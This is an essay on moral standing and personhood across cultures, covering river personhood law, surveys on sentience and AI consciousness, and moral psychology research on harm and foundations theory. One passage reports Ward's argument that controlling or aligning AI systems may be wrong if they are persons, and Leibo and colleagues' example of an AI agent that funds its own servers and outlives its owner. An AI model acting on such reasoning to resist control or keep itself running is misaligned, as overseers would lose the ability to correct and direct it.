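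Under New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, anyone may talk to the Whanganui River, but only the office of Te Pou Tupua can exercise the river's legal rights. The Ojibwa had no such office. When a trader dug up a large stone, a ceremonial leader named John Duck bent down and asked it whether it had ever been in his pavilion. He reported that the stone said no.

Those rights are narrower than the word "person" suggests. Te Awa Tupua received the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed, with some exceptions such as roads and railways, and cannot sell them. It did not receive ownership of the water, fish or wildlife. Parliament also preserved existing private property, public access and permits. People don't need Te Pou Tupua's consent to take water from the river or discharge into it, although they may need it to use the riverbed. Officials making decisions about the river under certain other laws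 must take its status and values into account, but they keep discretion over the result.

Parliament did not base any of this on a claim that the river can think or feel. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on Kramm, explain that in Māori legal thought the river is an ancestor that has already done its duty by making the local people who they are, and that they look after it in return. The sections of the Act that define the river's status mention the people's connection with it and responsibility to it but do not call it an ancestor, so legal personhood conveys only part of the Māori idea.

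### Feeling and moral standing

Many theorists would doubt that a river has moral standing. *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* explains that they have tended to assume that an act can wrong only something with interests, and that only sentient beings, those that can feel, have interests. The 2007 mind perception survey suggested that ordinary people also link moral concern to the capacity to feel, but most of the evidence came from Western participants.

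In *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, Jaeger and Bosten (2026) studied 1,255 people aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. They distinguished sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, from agency, the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. In every country, the moral standing participants gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was.

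This is good evidence that the link between sentience and moral standing extends beyond Western countries. The six countries differ greatly in religion, wealth and family life, so a culturally specific link would probably have been absent in at least one of them. The researchers could also compare sentience with agency within each country, so national differences in answering style are unlikely to explain the result. However, if participants answered questions about agency less consistently than those about sentience, agency would correlate less strongly with moral standing even if both mattered equally.

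The study cannot show that the link is universal, because all the participants came from Toloka, an online platform where people do small paid tasks. A Nigerian on such a platform may have more in common with an Italian on it than with a Nigerian farmer who has never been online, so a larger sample from the same platform would not solve the problem. Researchers would have to go to the communities most likely to answer differently, such as those that regard a river as an ancestor, and ask whether people there think the river can feel. The Ojibwa, for example, would fit the pattern if they gave Thunder Birds moral standing because they believed that Thunder Birds are aware.

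The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of influence. In a remark in Discover Magazine's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?*, Neldner argues that the mental capacities people attribute to animals determine their moral status, which lets people justify using them for food, medicine or entertainment. But people who already eat pigs may decide for that reason that pigs don't feel much.

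*Cruel nature* reports four studies in which people gave less moral standing to animals they considered harmful, whatever they thought of the animals' intelligence or capacity to feel. The researchers argue that harmfulness matters at least as much as either. Beliefs about minds may vary too little to explain many disagreements about animals. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys the public in many countries about AI, asked more than 1,000 people in 67 countries about animals. *Global Dialogues* reports that over 90% at least somewhat believed that animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. People who agree about this can still disagree about whether to eat animals, which would be a difference of use.

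### Two accounts of AI personhood

Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask when an AI system would be a person. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions, drawing on philosophers such as John Locke, Harry Frankfurt and Daniel Dennett:

- **Agency.** It is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals. Ward considers this essentially equivalent to saying that the system adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals.
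- **Theory of mind.** The system has beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and can use this understanding to communicate in language.
- **Self-awareness.** The system knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can reflect on itself well enough to change.

Ward found mixed evidence of personhood in language models of GPT-4's generation. Some outperformed people on some theory-of-mind tasks, but their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ward knew of no test of whether a model can reflect on its own goals. Ward argues that if AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to try to control them or align them with human values.

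Thunder Birds, as the Ojibwa describe them, meet all three conditions because they have purposes, talk, and understand people and themselves. However, Ward's two ways of describing agency lead to different conclusions about thunder itself. The old couple in the tent found it useful to treat thunder as someone speaking to them. A meteorologist would find no sign that thunder adapts to achieve a goal. Anyone using a test based on usefulness therefore needs to specify whose purposes the description should serve.

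The case for the Whanganui River is weaker, because Parliament did not attribute any beliefs to it. The river could arguably still qualify through the people involved, since the Act describes Te Awa Tupua as including communities that work together for its health, and it acts through Te Pou Tupua much as a company acts through its directors. But it would then qualify only because humans think for it, and that is not why Māori call it an ancestor.

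Ward's conditions also omit the capacity to feel, which was the capacity most closely linked to moral standing in all six countries. An AI system might plan, understand others and reflect on its aims without feeling anything, while a mouse can feel pain without doing any of these. So someone who thinks it is wrong to control a system that meets all three conditions would still have to explain why these capacities matter morally if the system may not feel anything.

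Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and some owed to it, and think it is a mistake to look for the essence of a person. Societies assign these obligations because doing so is useful, and they can assign some without the rest. For example, an AI system might be able to sign contracts and face penalties without being able to vote. It would need only a stable identity, so that others could find it, communicate with it and hold it to account.

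Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, as courts do with ships. They also imagine an AI system that has preserved a community's language and history for generations. The community might come to regard the system as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it, as Māori do for the river.

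This account fits the Whanganui Act well, because Parliament gave the river some of a person's usual rights and withheld others to settle a dispute between peoples with different legal traditions. It also captures part of the Ojibwa case, since humans and their other-than-human grandfathers have obligations to each other. But the Ojibwa did not think they had made the sun a person. Hallowell warned against saying that they "personify" natural objects, because this implies that they first saw a lifeless thing and then treated it as a person. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they are explaining how the status works, whatever the people who use it believe. But those beliefs still affect what people do. An Ojibwa man who became convinced that thunder was only a noise would have a reason to stop listening for words in it, however useful the habit had been.

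A more serious problem, which Gyekye raised against Menkiti, is that a society that assigns personhood for its own purposes can also withhold it. An AI system that could suffer might go unprotected because protection would be expensive. Leibo and colleagues deny that any fact about what an AI system "really is" can settle how to treat it, but a society could surely be wrong about whether something is in pain. Their account is therefore a better guide to legal personhood than to moral standing.

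### What surveys ask about AI

Measured public opinion on AI minds depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 36.3% of participants reported having felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". The Collective Intelligence Project summarizes this as one in three people believing their AI might be conscious, but someone could say yes because a chatbot had given good advice about a quarrel. When the researchers asked what had given people this impression, 45 participants agreed that it was because the AI had given the feedback they expected.

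Agnew, the organization's research director, describes a sharp regional divide on this question, with people in Arabic-speaking regions rejecting AI consciousness and people in Southern Europe open to it. The sample of 1,023 people is small for such comparisons. If it covered all 70 countries in the project, it would average only about 15 people per country. The words for "conscious" in different languages may also differ in meaning.

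The researchers also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. About 58% found spontaneous questions suggesting curiosity at least somewhat convincing, and 54% said the same of learning and adapting over time. Only 36.5% were convinced by statements of empathy. This question is more informative than the first because it concerns people's criteria. If Agnew had broken the answers down by country, they might have shown whether regions disagree about what consciousness is or only about whether AI has it.

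People's judgments about AI minds vary widely with how the question is asked. The University of Waterloo reports a study in which two-thirds of participants credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, which could be very small. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked participants to rate AI systems alongside animals and objects. Participants rated many of the systems as having about as much capacity for experience as a rock, and even the highest-rated, a robot dog, scored far below an ant. People may be less willing to call a chatbot slightly conscious when they have to compare it with living things.

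In a survey of Americans by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), 71% agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights. Both questions were about systems that can feel, so even someone who thinks no machine will ever feel anything could answer yes. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* summarizes earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand, in which generally only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots.

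The Japanese and Chinese results are a check on the popular idea that East Asians are especially accepting of robots. *Rethinking personhood and agency* cites research in which people in Japan, Korea and China were more open to social robots than Westerners were, and links this to the Confucian view that people become fully human through their roles. Even if that explanation is right, a family can welcome a robot as a companion without believing that it has rights or that its interests count for their own sake.

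## Whether harm is the core of wrongdoing everywhere

In all six countries that Jaeger and Bosten studied, people gave more moral standing to beings they thought could feel. This would make sense if people everywhere thought of wrongdoing as hurting someone, as some psychologists believe they do. Others point to societies that condemn acts with no obvious victim, such as eating a forbidden food.

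### Moral and conventional rules

Much of the debate goes back to the American psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) gives the example of a boy who wears jeans to a school that requires a uniform. Children say this is wrong, but would be fine at a school with different rules. But they say that hitting is wrong in any town or country, even if adults allow it. On Turiel's account, children can see that hitting hurts, so nobody has to tell them it is wrong, whereas wearing jeans is not bad in itself.

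Turiel claimed that people everywhere separate moral rules from conventions, and that they do so by asking whether an act harms people, treats them unjustly or violates their rights. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Researchers in several non-Western countries, and in an Amish-Mennonite community in the United States, found that children do draw the distinction in clear cases such as hitting and dress codes.

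*Culture and moral development* (1987), by the anthropologist Richard Shweder with Mahapatra and Miller, challenged both claims. They interviewed adults and children from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in Orissa, and from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. Their list of offences included some specific to India, such as an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. All the Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal obligations, while the Americans thought some of these rules were conventions. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

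### The widow who eats fish

A rule in Bhubaneswar forbids widows to eat fish. Americans see this as an arbitrary custom, but Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that people in Bhubaneswar do not. People there believe that fish stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it is wrong to insult one's husband. On this reading, the two groups agree about what makes an act wrong but disagree about what fish does and whether the dead can take offence. That would be a difference of extension, because one group counts the dead among those who can be hurt.

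This is a good reply, but it shows only that people in Bhubaneswar can describe the widow's meal as harmful. They may condemn it for another reason, for example because they think a wife's duties continue after her husband dies, and mention his spirit when asked to explain. A researcher could ask whether a widow may eat a kind of fish that has no effect on sexual appetite. If people still said no, the harm would explain little of their objection.

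The reply also fits poorly with Turiel's own theory. Turiel had argued that children recognize moral offences because they can see the damage or infer it from what they see. But nobody can see a spirit take offence, so a child in Bhubaneswar has to learn from adults that the dead husband is upset, just as a child in Chicago has to learn the rules about school uniforms.

Turiel and colleagues' second objection was that the Americans in Shweder's study also gave few answers that treated rules as conventions, although Americans in Turiel's studies had given many. Perhaps Shweder's questions made almost any rule look moral. If so, people in Bhubaneswar might still think less in terms of convention than Americans do, but it would be too strong to say that they hardly have the idea.

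Wainryb's more general objection to cultural psychology, in *Moral lives across cultures*, is that members of a culture differ from one another, and some resist its norms or try to change them. A rule about what widows may eat seems likely to be resisted, since it restricts the widows themselves. But Shweder's team interviewed men and women from both ends of the caste system, and all the Indian groups gave broadly the same answer. The interviewees may have privately resented some of the rules, but there was no sign that only privileged people considered them binding.

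### Autonomy, community and divinity

Shweder later proposed that people draw on three moral codes, which societies use to different degrees. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and morality protects people's choices, rights and welfare. This is close to what Turiel meant by morality. In the ethics of community, a person holds a position in a larger group, and wrongdoing means failing in the duties of that position, for example by disobeying a parent. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure, so degrading or polluting acts are wrong even if nobody else suffers. Hindu rules about purity and many of the food and sex taboos in Leviticus are examples.

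Under the code of autonomy, what the widow eats is her own business unless it hurts someone. Under community, she may be failing in her role as a widow, and under divinity she may be polluting herself. If Shweder is right, people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago differ in what can make an act wrong at all.

Shweder thought that secular Western societies had narrowed morality to autonomy. Research by Joan Miller, who had worked on the Bhubaneswar study, partly fits this view. In a range of situations, almost all the Indian participants thought people had a moral obligation to help friends and strangers, while North Americans considered it a personal choice. But refusing to help can leave someone worse off, so both groups may have cared about harm and disagreed about who has to prevent it. To separate Shweder's theory from Turiel's, researchers needed acts that people would condemn even when they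 saw no harm.

### Offensive acts without victims

Haidt and colleagues tried to write stories about acts that offend people but harm no one. In one, a woman cleans her toilet with a flag. In another, a man has sex with a chicken carcass and then eats it. Anyone involved consents, and the acts take place in private because Turiel had pointed out that public acts such as flag burning can hurt onlookers.

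The researchers interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the wealthy south of Brazil, and in Recife in its poorer north-east. In each city they compared people of high and low social class. They asked participants whether someone should stop or punish the person in each story, and whether the act would be wrong even where local custom allowed it. If morality depends on harm, participants who saw an act as harmless should have tolerated it.

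College students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them on moral grounds. Among those who condemned them, emotional reactions to an act predicted judgements better than views about whether it was harmful.

Haidt later wrote that social class had made much more difference than nationality. This is a problem for anyone who compares countries by testing students. If the researchers had interviewed only students at elite universities, they would have found good support for Turiel. The class difference also means that the contrast between a harm-based West and a broader morality elsewhere is too simple, since a poor Philadelphian may have more in common with a poor Brazilian on this point than with a student in the same city.

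The study's weakness is that the researchers decided which stories were harmless, and participants didn't always agree. On a story of consensual incest, 45% of adults called the act wrong everywhere and 64% wanted it punished, but 59% also named someone it had hurt. Edward Royzman and colleagues later asked people whether they believed that sex between a brother and sister in a similar story would have no bad consequences. Many didn't, even when an interviewer argued with them. Their doubts may have been reasonable, since incest usually does cause harm in real life.

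These results weaken the claim that people condemn acts they regard as harmless, but they don't show that harm was the reason for the condemnation. Some people who condemned the act may not be among the 59% who named a victim, and Haidt and colleagues found that emotion predicted condemnation better than perceived harm did. People disgusted by an act may look for a victim afterwards.

### Dyadic morality

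The theory of dyadic morality starts from the idea that harm is in the eye of the beholder. The psychologist Kurt Gray, who also worked on the 2007 mind perception survey, has developed it with several colleagues. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm is something people perceive, usually quickly and without reasoning, and it comes in degrees.
2. An act looks harmful when an intentional agent seems to damage a vulnerable "patient", meaning a being that can suffer.
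3. The more harmful an act looks, the more immoral people think it is.
4. Cultures differ in who they think can be hurt and by what, so they condemn different acts.

"Dyadic" refers to the pair of agent and patient. People who read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried, judge that he did something wrong, even though "gish" is not a word. They don't need to know what he did, because the sentence describes someone who meant to act and someone who suffered. A falling tree that crushes a house does no harm in this sense, because it has no intentions. The requirement of intention fits Los Angeles better than Yasawa, where people gave intentions less weight.

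Gray and colleagues think an immoral act involves harm, but also breaks a norm and makes people feel bad. Spitting in your own soup before eating it breaks a norm and makes people feel bad, but they consider it disgusting rather than immoral because it has no victim.

The fourth step is how the theory accounts for cultural differences. Brahmans in India hold that an eldest son must keep a vegetarian diet after his father's death to remove the pollution that death brings, and that his father's soul suffers if he eats chicken. The Hua of New Guinea believe that community members' blood is intertwined, so someone who defiles their own body endangers everyone. People who believe in the evil eye think a glance can injure. In all these cases people see an agent, a victim and damage, although an outsider may see no harm.

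In *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2025) extend this into a general account of moral diversity. They argue that people everywhere build perceptions of harm from the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but that the result depends on culture. Shweder's three codes would then describe what people say about wrongdoing, while a single process would produce their judgements. Their account generalises Turiel's reply about the widow, but it does not require the harm to be visible.

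The theory has some direct support. When people sorted acts as quickly as they could, they recognized murder and rape as harmful in about 600 milliseconds, adultery in about 700 and gossip in about 850. They took about as long to judge each act immoral. When participants were asked for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named something harmful, such as murder or abuse, but people in Shanghai and Beijing tend to give different examples.

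### "Immoral" and *bu daode*

Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, in *Immorality East and West* (2015), ran three studies of what people call immoral, or *bu daode* in the standard Chinese translation. In the first study, 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Students in Vancouver and Melbourne most often mentioned stealing and harming others. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering and spitting in the street, and in Beijing they included neglecting duties to one's parents and breaking rules of public civility. Killing was among the ten most frequent answers in both Western cities, but students in Shanghai and Beijing almost never mentioned it.

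A list like this shows what comes to mind first, which may not be what people consider worst. So the second study gave 480 students the same 26 acts and asked them to sort each as immoral, as "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or as not wrong at all. Here are the percentages who chose "immoral" for some of the acts:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
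| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Intentionally hurting someone | 76 | 65 | 55 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16 | 35 | 75 |
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

The other 58% of the Beijing students still called killing wrong but thought *bu daode* was not the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that killing may be too extreme for the word. In the Confucian tradition, people become virtuous through courteous behaviour in daily life, and Chinese thinkers have long left serious crimes to the law.

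The third study tested whether Chinese participants thought spitting did more damage, for example to public health, than Westerners did. It asked 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese people to sort the acts again and rate how harmful and how uncivilized each one was. The two groups largely agreed about harm (a correlation of 0.80 across the 26 acts). Among Americans, the share of people who called an act immoral correlated more strongly with its harmfulness (0.92) than with its incivility (0.75). Among the Chinese, it correlated strongly with incivility (0.83) and only weakly with harmfulness (0.27).

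Participants' own ratings gave a less extreme picture. Each person had sorted some acts as immoral and others as merely wrong, so the researchers could compare the two sets. On a six-point scale, Americans rated the immoral acts 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilized than the merely wrong ones. Chinese participants rated them 0.36 points more harmful and 0.84 points more uncivilized, so they did associate *bu daode* with harm, though less than with incivility. The correlation of 0.27 is also imprecise because it rests on 26 acts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60.

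Buchtel and colleagues conclude that perceptions of harm do not characterize moral judgement in every culture. This follows if the Chinese term *bu daode* expresses the kind of judgement that the theory of dyadic morality describes. If the term means something closer to "ill-bred", the Chinese participants were making a different kind of judgement.

### Whether the difference is only one of word

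Buchtel and colleagues checked the translation of "immoral" as *bu daode* with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Sixteen translated the word themselves, and 15 of them wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all chose *bu daode* over a word closer to "evil". This rules out a careless translation, but the check has the same weakness as back-translation, because the students may just have given the dictionary equivalent.

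Students in Hong Kong answered in Chinese and saw the same word as students in Beijing, but 75% of them called killing *bu daode*. In the first study, the frequencies of their examples correlated with those from Melbourne (0.58) and Vancouver (0.40). The correlations with Beijing (0.22) and Shanghai (0.15) were too weak to distinguish from zero. Buchtel and colleagues take this as evidence that culture shaped the answers, not just the word. Hong Kong schools have mixed Confucian, Christian and liberal ideas in moral education.

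This shows that the written word alone does not determine how people answer, but a difference in what the word means to them could still explain the results. In Hong Kong, where many people also use English, *daode* may have taken on some of the meaning of "moral", as often happens when translators pair a word with a foreign one. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing would then be using the same characters in different senses, while agreeing about how bad killing is.

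Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, asked people in the United States, China and Lithuania for examples of either immoral (*bu daode*) or "uncultured" (*bu wenming*) behaviour. Of the 20 most common examples, 12 were the same for both words in China, compared with five in Lithuania and two in the United States. Killing was the most common American example of immorality, mentioned by 82% of participants. In Lithuania 38% mentioned it, and in China only one participant did.

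They then tried two other Chinese words for "immoral". The first was *bu lunli*, which refers to proper human relationships. Examples of it included insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of parents, and the ten most common shared only stealing and adultery with the American ten. The second, *bu hefa*, shared killing, stealing, cheating and rape, but it means "illegal" and is not a natural translation of "immoral". Chinese seems to divide the acts that Americans call immoral among several words, which concern public behaviour, personal relationships and the law.

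Dranseika and colleagues want to show at least that *daode* does not mean "moral". They also make a stronger argument. Western psychologists define morality partly by contrast with etiquette, so if Chinese speakers draw no such contrast, their norms have a different structure.

The evidence for the missing contrast is weaker than it looks because "uncultured" is an odd word to use for the comparison. American participants gave examples such as farting and picking one's nose. In Buchtel's third study, Americans instead rated how "uncivilized" acts were, and those ratings closely tracked whether they called the acts immoral. Americans may therefore also connect immorality with incivility when researchers use a different English word. This problem affects the Chinese data less, since littering and spitting ranked near the top for both words.

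### Leaving out the word

A better approach is to avoid the word altogether. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 students in Shenyang, in north-east China, stories about various offences and used Turiel's test. Students said whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if people they respected accepted it, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. A student who answered yes to all three questions was treating the rule as Turiel thought people treat moral rules.

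By this test, 95% treated laughing at a disabled person as a moral offence, and 91% said the same of killing a squirrel. But 87% also considered spitting a moral offence and 67% considered swearing one, though Turiel would have classed both as conventional. Not every traditional rule counted as moral. While 68% thought it universally wrong not to visit one's parents, only 4% thought so about not having children.

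These answers are hard to attribute to the word *daode*, since the questions about wrongness did not contain it. The study had no Western comparison group, and some Americans might also consider spitting wrong everywhere. However, Dranseika and colleagues report that in another of their studies, which also avoided the word, Chinese participants treated conventional offences this way more often than Americans did.

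Berniūnas and colleagues also asked why each act was wrong. Across all the stories, students who thought an act more uncultured were more likely to treat it as a moral offence, with a coefficient of 0.51 for each point on a seven-point scale. The coefficient for suffering was 0.31. Suffering clearly mattered, even though it had seemed marginal in the lists of *bu daode* acts. It is less clear that being uncultured matters more, because the uncertainty ranges of the two coefficients overlap.

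*Bu wenming* may also be a broad term of disapproval. Students agreed more strongly that killing the squirrel was uncultured (6.4 out of 7) than that it caused suffering (5.2). If the word means something like "shameful", we would expect it to predict condemnation, and we learn little about people's reasons when it does.

The difference over *bu daode* therefore seems partly linguistic, since the English and Chinese words cover different acts. A Beijing student who does not call murder *bu daode* is not excusing it. There is also moderately good evidence that many Chinese students do not separate manners from morality as sharply as Turiel's theory requires.

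### Whether perceived harm can be tested

A critic of dyadic morality may feel that the theory can't be proved wrong. If any condemned act counts as harmful once somebody thinks of a victim, the theory is compatible with every possible set of moral rules. Someone could say that spitting spreads disease, that a widow's meal offends a spirit, or that a woman who cleans her toilet with a flag insults the people who died for it.

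Defenders reply that the theory predicts people will condemn acts more strongly the more harmful they find them, which researchers can test by measuring both judgements. Defenders define harm as damage that someone intentionally causes to a vulnerable being. This is narrower than "bad", so perceived harm could easily fail to match people's moral judgements. It would count against the theory if people often considered acts very harmful but quite acceptable, or harmless but seriously wrong. Defenders allow for exceptions, such as self-defence, but expect few.

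In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues measured who people think is especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment. Across twelve studies, these assumptions predicted moral judgements and charitable behaviour. They usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations, which are separate kinds of concern such as loyalty and purity. This answers the charge that the theory can't fail, because people's views of how vulnerable the environment is could have turned out to be unrelated to what they condemn. But liberals and conservatives are a much narrower range of people than Brahmans, Hua and students in Beijing.

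Gray and colleagues think that people condemn acts they see as harmful, but also that people who already believe an act is wrong begin to see victims. This makes the theory harder to test, because perceived harm and condemnation would be correlated even if condemnation usually came first, as Haidt and colleagues suspected. To show that perceived harm causes condemnation, researchers have to change people's beliefs about who can be hurt and see whether their condemnation changes too.

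The Chinese results come closest to a failed prediction. A defender of the theory can object that *bu daode* is the wrong word to test, and the evidence on translation supports this. But searching the Chinese vocabulary for a word that matches harm would not be a fair test, because the word would be chosen to fit the theory. The Shenyang study is fairer because it used Turiel's criteria, which the researchers chose in advance.

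In two of its stories, students thought that hitting someone with a ruler caused slightly more suffering than spitting did (4.95 against 4.59 out of 7), but only 58% considered hitting wrong everywhere, compared with 87% for spitting. Different students judged the two acts, and some may have seen the ruler as ordinary discipline, so the comparison is not decisive. Still, if condemnation simply rose with perceived harm, one would expect more students to consider hitting wrong everywhere than spitting.

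Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, describes later studies in which people explained to an imagined child why various acts were wrong. Americans repeatedly cited harm, even saying that disgusting acts were wrong because people harmed themselves by doing them. Chinese participants talked about character, calling the acts disrespectful, impolite or unsympathetic. In Hong Kong, the most common objection to harmful acts was that they were disrespectful.

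Buchtel points out that these participants could equally argue that all moral rules come down to respect and good character. Murder would then be an extreme form of disrespect, just as defenders of dyadic morality treat spitting as a mild form of harm. Since defenders of either theory can redescribe every offence in their preferred terms, these redescriptions are poor evidence for either one. Better evidence would come from acts for which the theories imply different judgments, such as injuring someone while being perfectly polite.

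## Moral foundations theory outside the West

Haidt, who had asked Brazilians and Americans about offensive but harmless acts, came to think that morality has several roots, and that offences can't all be traced back to harm or all to disrespect. In 2004 Haidt and Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere can draw on the same few kinds of moral concern, or foundations, and that each society builds its own morality from them. The original list had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

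Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, divide moral foundations theory into four claims. The first is that people are born with an evolved rough draft of morality. The second is that experience and culture edit this draft, so children in different places end up with different rules. The third is that the draft contains several foundations, and the fourth is that people usually judge by quick intuition, then look for reasons.

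Defenders of dyadic morality mainly dispute moral foundations theory's claim that there are several foundations. They also hold that people judge quickly and that culture shapes what people see as harmful. Moral foundations theory's claim that people are born with a first draft of morality is the hardest to test, because much of the research relies on questionnaires for adults, and adults in every society may have learned similar concerns from facing similar problems. The theory's founders ask for evidence that a concern is innate before they call it a foundation. But they only require the concern to be widespread, so a single society without it would not refute them.

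### The first questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong. One of the fairness considerations is whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other part, they rate how much they agree with moral statements, such as the purity statement that disgusting acts are wrong even when they hurt nobody.

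Among Americans, scores for care and fairness tend to correlate, as do scores for loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. In an early comparison, people from Asia cared more than Westerners about loyalty and purity, and only very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. But all the participants answered in English on a Western academic website.

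The Moral Foundations Questionnaire did badly in tests of measurement invariance, the condition under which a score means the same thing in two groups. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews the results. The questionnaire failed at every level in a comparison of Iran with the United States, where the items did not group into the same five foundations and the loadings and intercepts differed. The researchers also struggled to translate a statement that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural". Among young Muslims in the Pakistani Punjab, the questionnaire did not reliably measure the original five foundations. A shorter, 20-item version, tested in 27 countries, lacked the invariance needed to compare them.

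Some of the poor fit came from the questionnaire itself, not from cultural differences. The five foundations did not appear in a British study either, where the answers fitted two broad concerns, compassion and traditionalism. Even in countries where five factors fitted better than one or two, the fit was still worse than psychologists normally accept.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They tested the short version in 30 societies, divided into a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD bloc, and found the same five factors in both. This conflicts less with the 27-country test than it seems to, because the loadings differed between the blocs. The result suggests that people in both blocs have five kinds of concern, but it does not justify ranking countries by their scores. Atari and colleagues also object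 to the two-way split. A model can fit two large blocs and still fail in some of the societies within them.

### A second questionnaire

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire and tested it in 25 populations. They began with 116 statements and cut them to 50 after trials with 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 200 in each, and kept 36. In a third study, 1,410 people, mostly Americans but also Indians and Canadians, answered both the old and new questionnaires. On average, the new one explained 37% of the variation in 30 other measures, such as religiosity and empathy, and the old one explained 30%.

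The main change to the theory was to divide fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. Scores on the two were almost unrelated in most countries, with an average correlation of 0.21 and a range from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence for separating them, because if they were opposite ends of one scale, people who scored high on one would score low on the other. However, the questionnaire measures equality narrowly. All six equality statements concern money, rewards or resources, so someone who wants equal treatment in court but not equal incomes could score low.

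The same six factors fitted the answers in all 19 countries. To decide whether average scores were comparable, the researchers used a fairly lenient test, which tolerates different intercepts in up to 25% of cases. They also correlated the scores with a survey-based measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States:

| Foundation | What a high scorer believes, for example | Intercepts that differed (%) | Correlation with distance from the US |
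|---|---|---|---|
| Care | We should comfort people in pain | 5.3 | 0.16 |
| Equality | Equal incomes would improve society | 21.9 | 0.16 |
| Proportionality | Harder workers should earn more | 11.4 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | Children should learn loyalty to their country | 24.6 | 0.25 |
| Authority | Obeying one's parents is a virtue | 16.7 | 0.15 |
| Purity | Chastity is a virtue | 39.5 | 0.43 |

Purity failed the invariance test and loyalty barely passed. A less obvious problem is that the scores may reflect a general habit of agreeing, because all 36 statements are worded so that agreement raises the score. All six scores rose with distance from the United States, although the rise for equality was not statistically significant. Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations and Japan the lowest on five. Egyptians may care more about nearly everything than Japanese people do,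 but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern without failing the invariance test.

Atari and colleagues also examined which foundations go together. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters, while in Peru equality grouped with purity. In the remaining 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The researchers conclude that the division between individualizing and binding concerns is not universal. This is plausible, but respondents' habit of agreeing with survey items could help merge the clusters, and 200 people is a small sample for mapping how the foundations are linked.

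The correlations are also calculated across people. If New Zealanders who value authority are no more likely than others to value equality, that describes how opinions are distributed in New Zealand. It is weak evidence for a difference in structure because it doesn't show that any individual New Zealander's concept of wrongdoing is organized differently.

Later studies broadly support the six foundations. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found that they fitted Polish answers acceptably. According to Wild and colleagues, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) found similar support in Turkey, while loyalty split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation in American and British data. Wild and colleagues' own data from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana supported the six foundations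 but only weakly supported grouping them into individualizing and binding ones.

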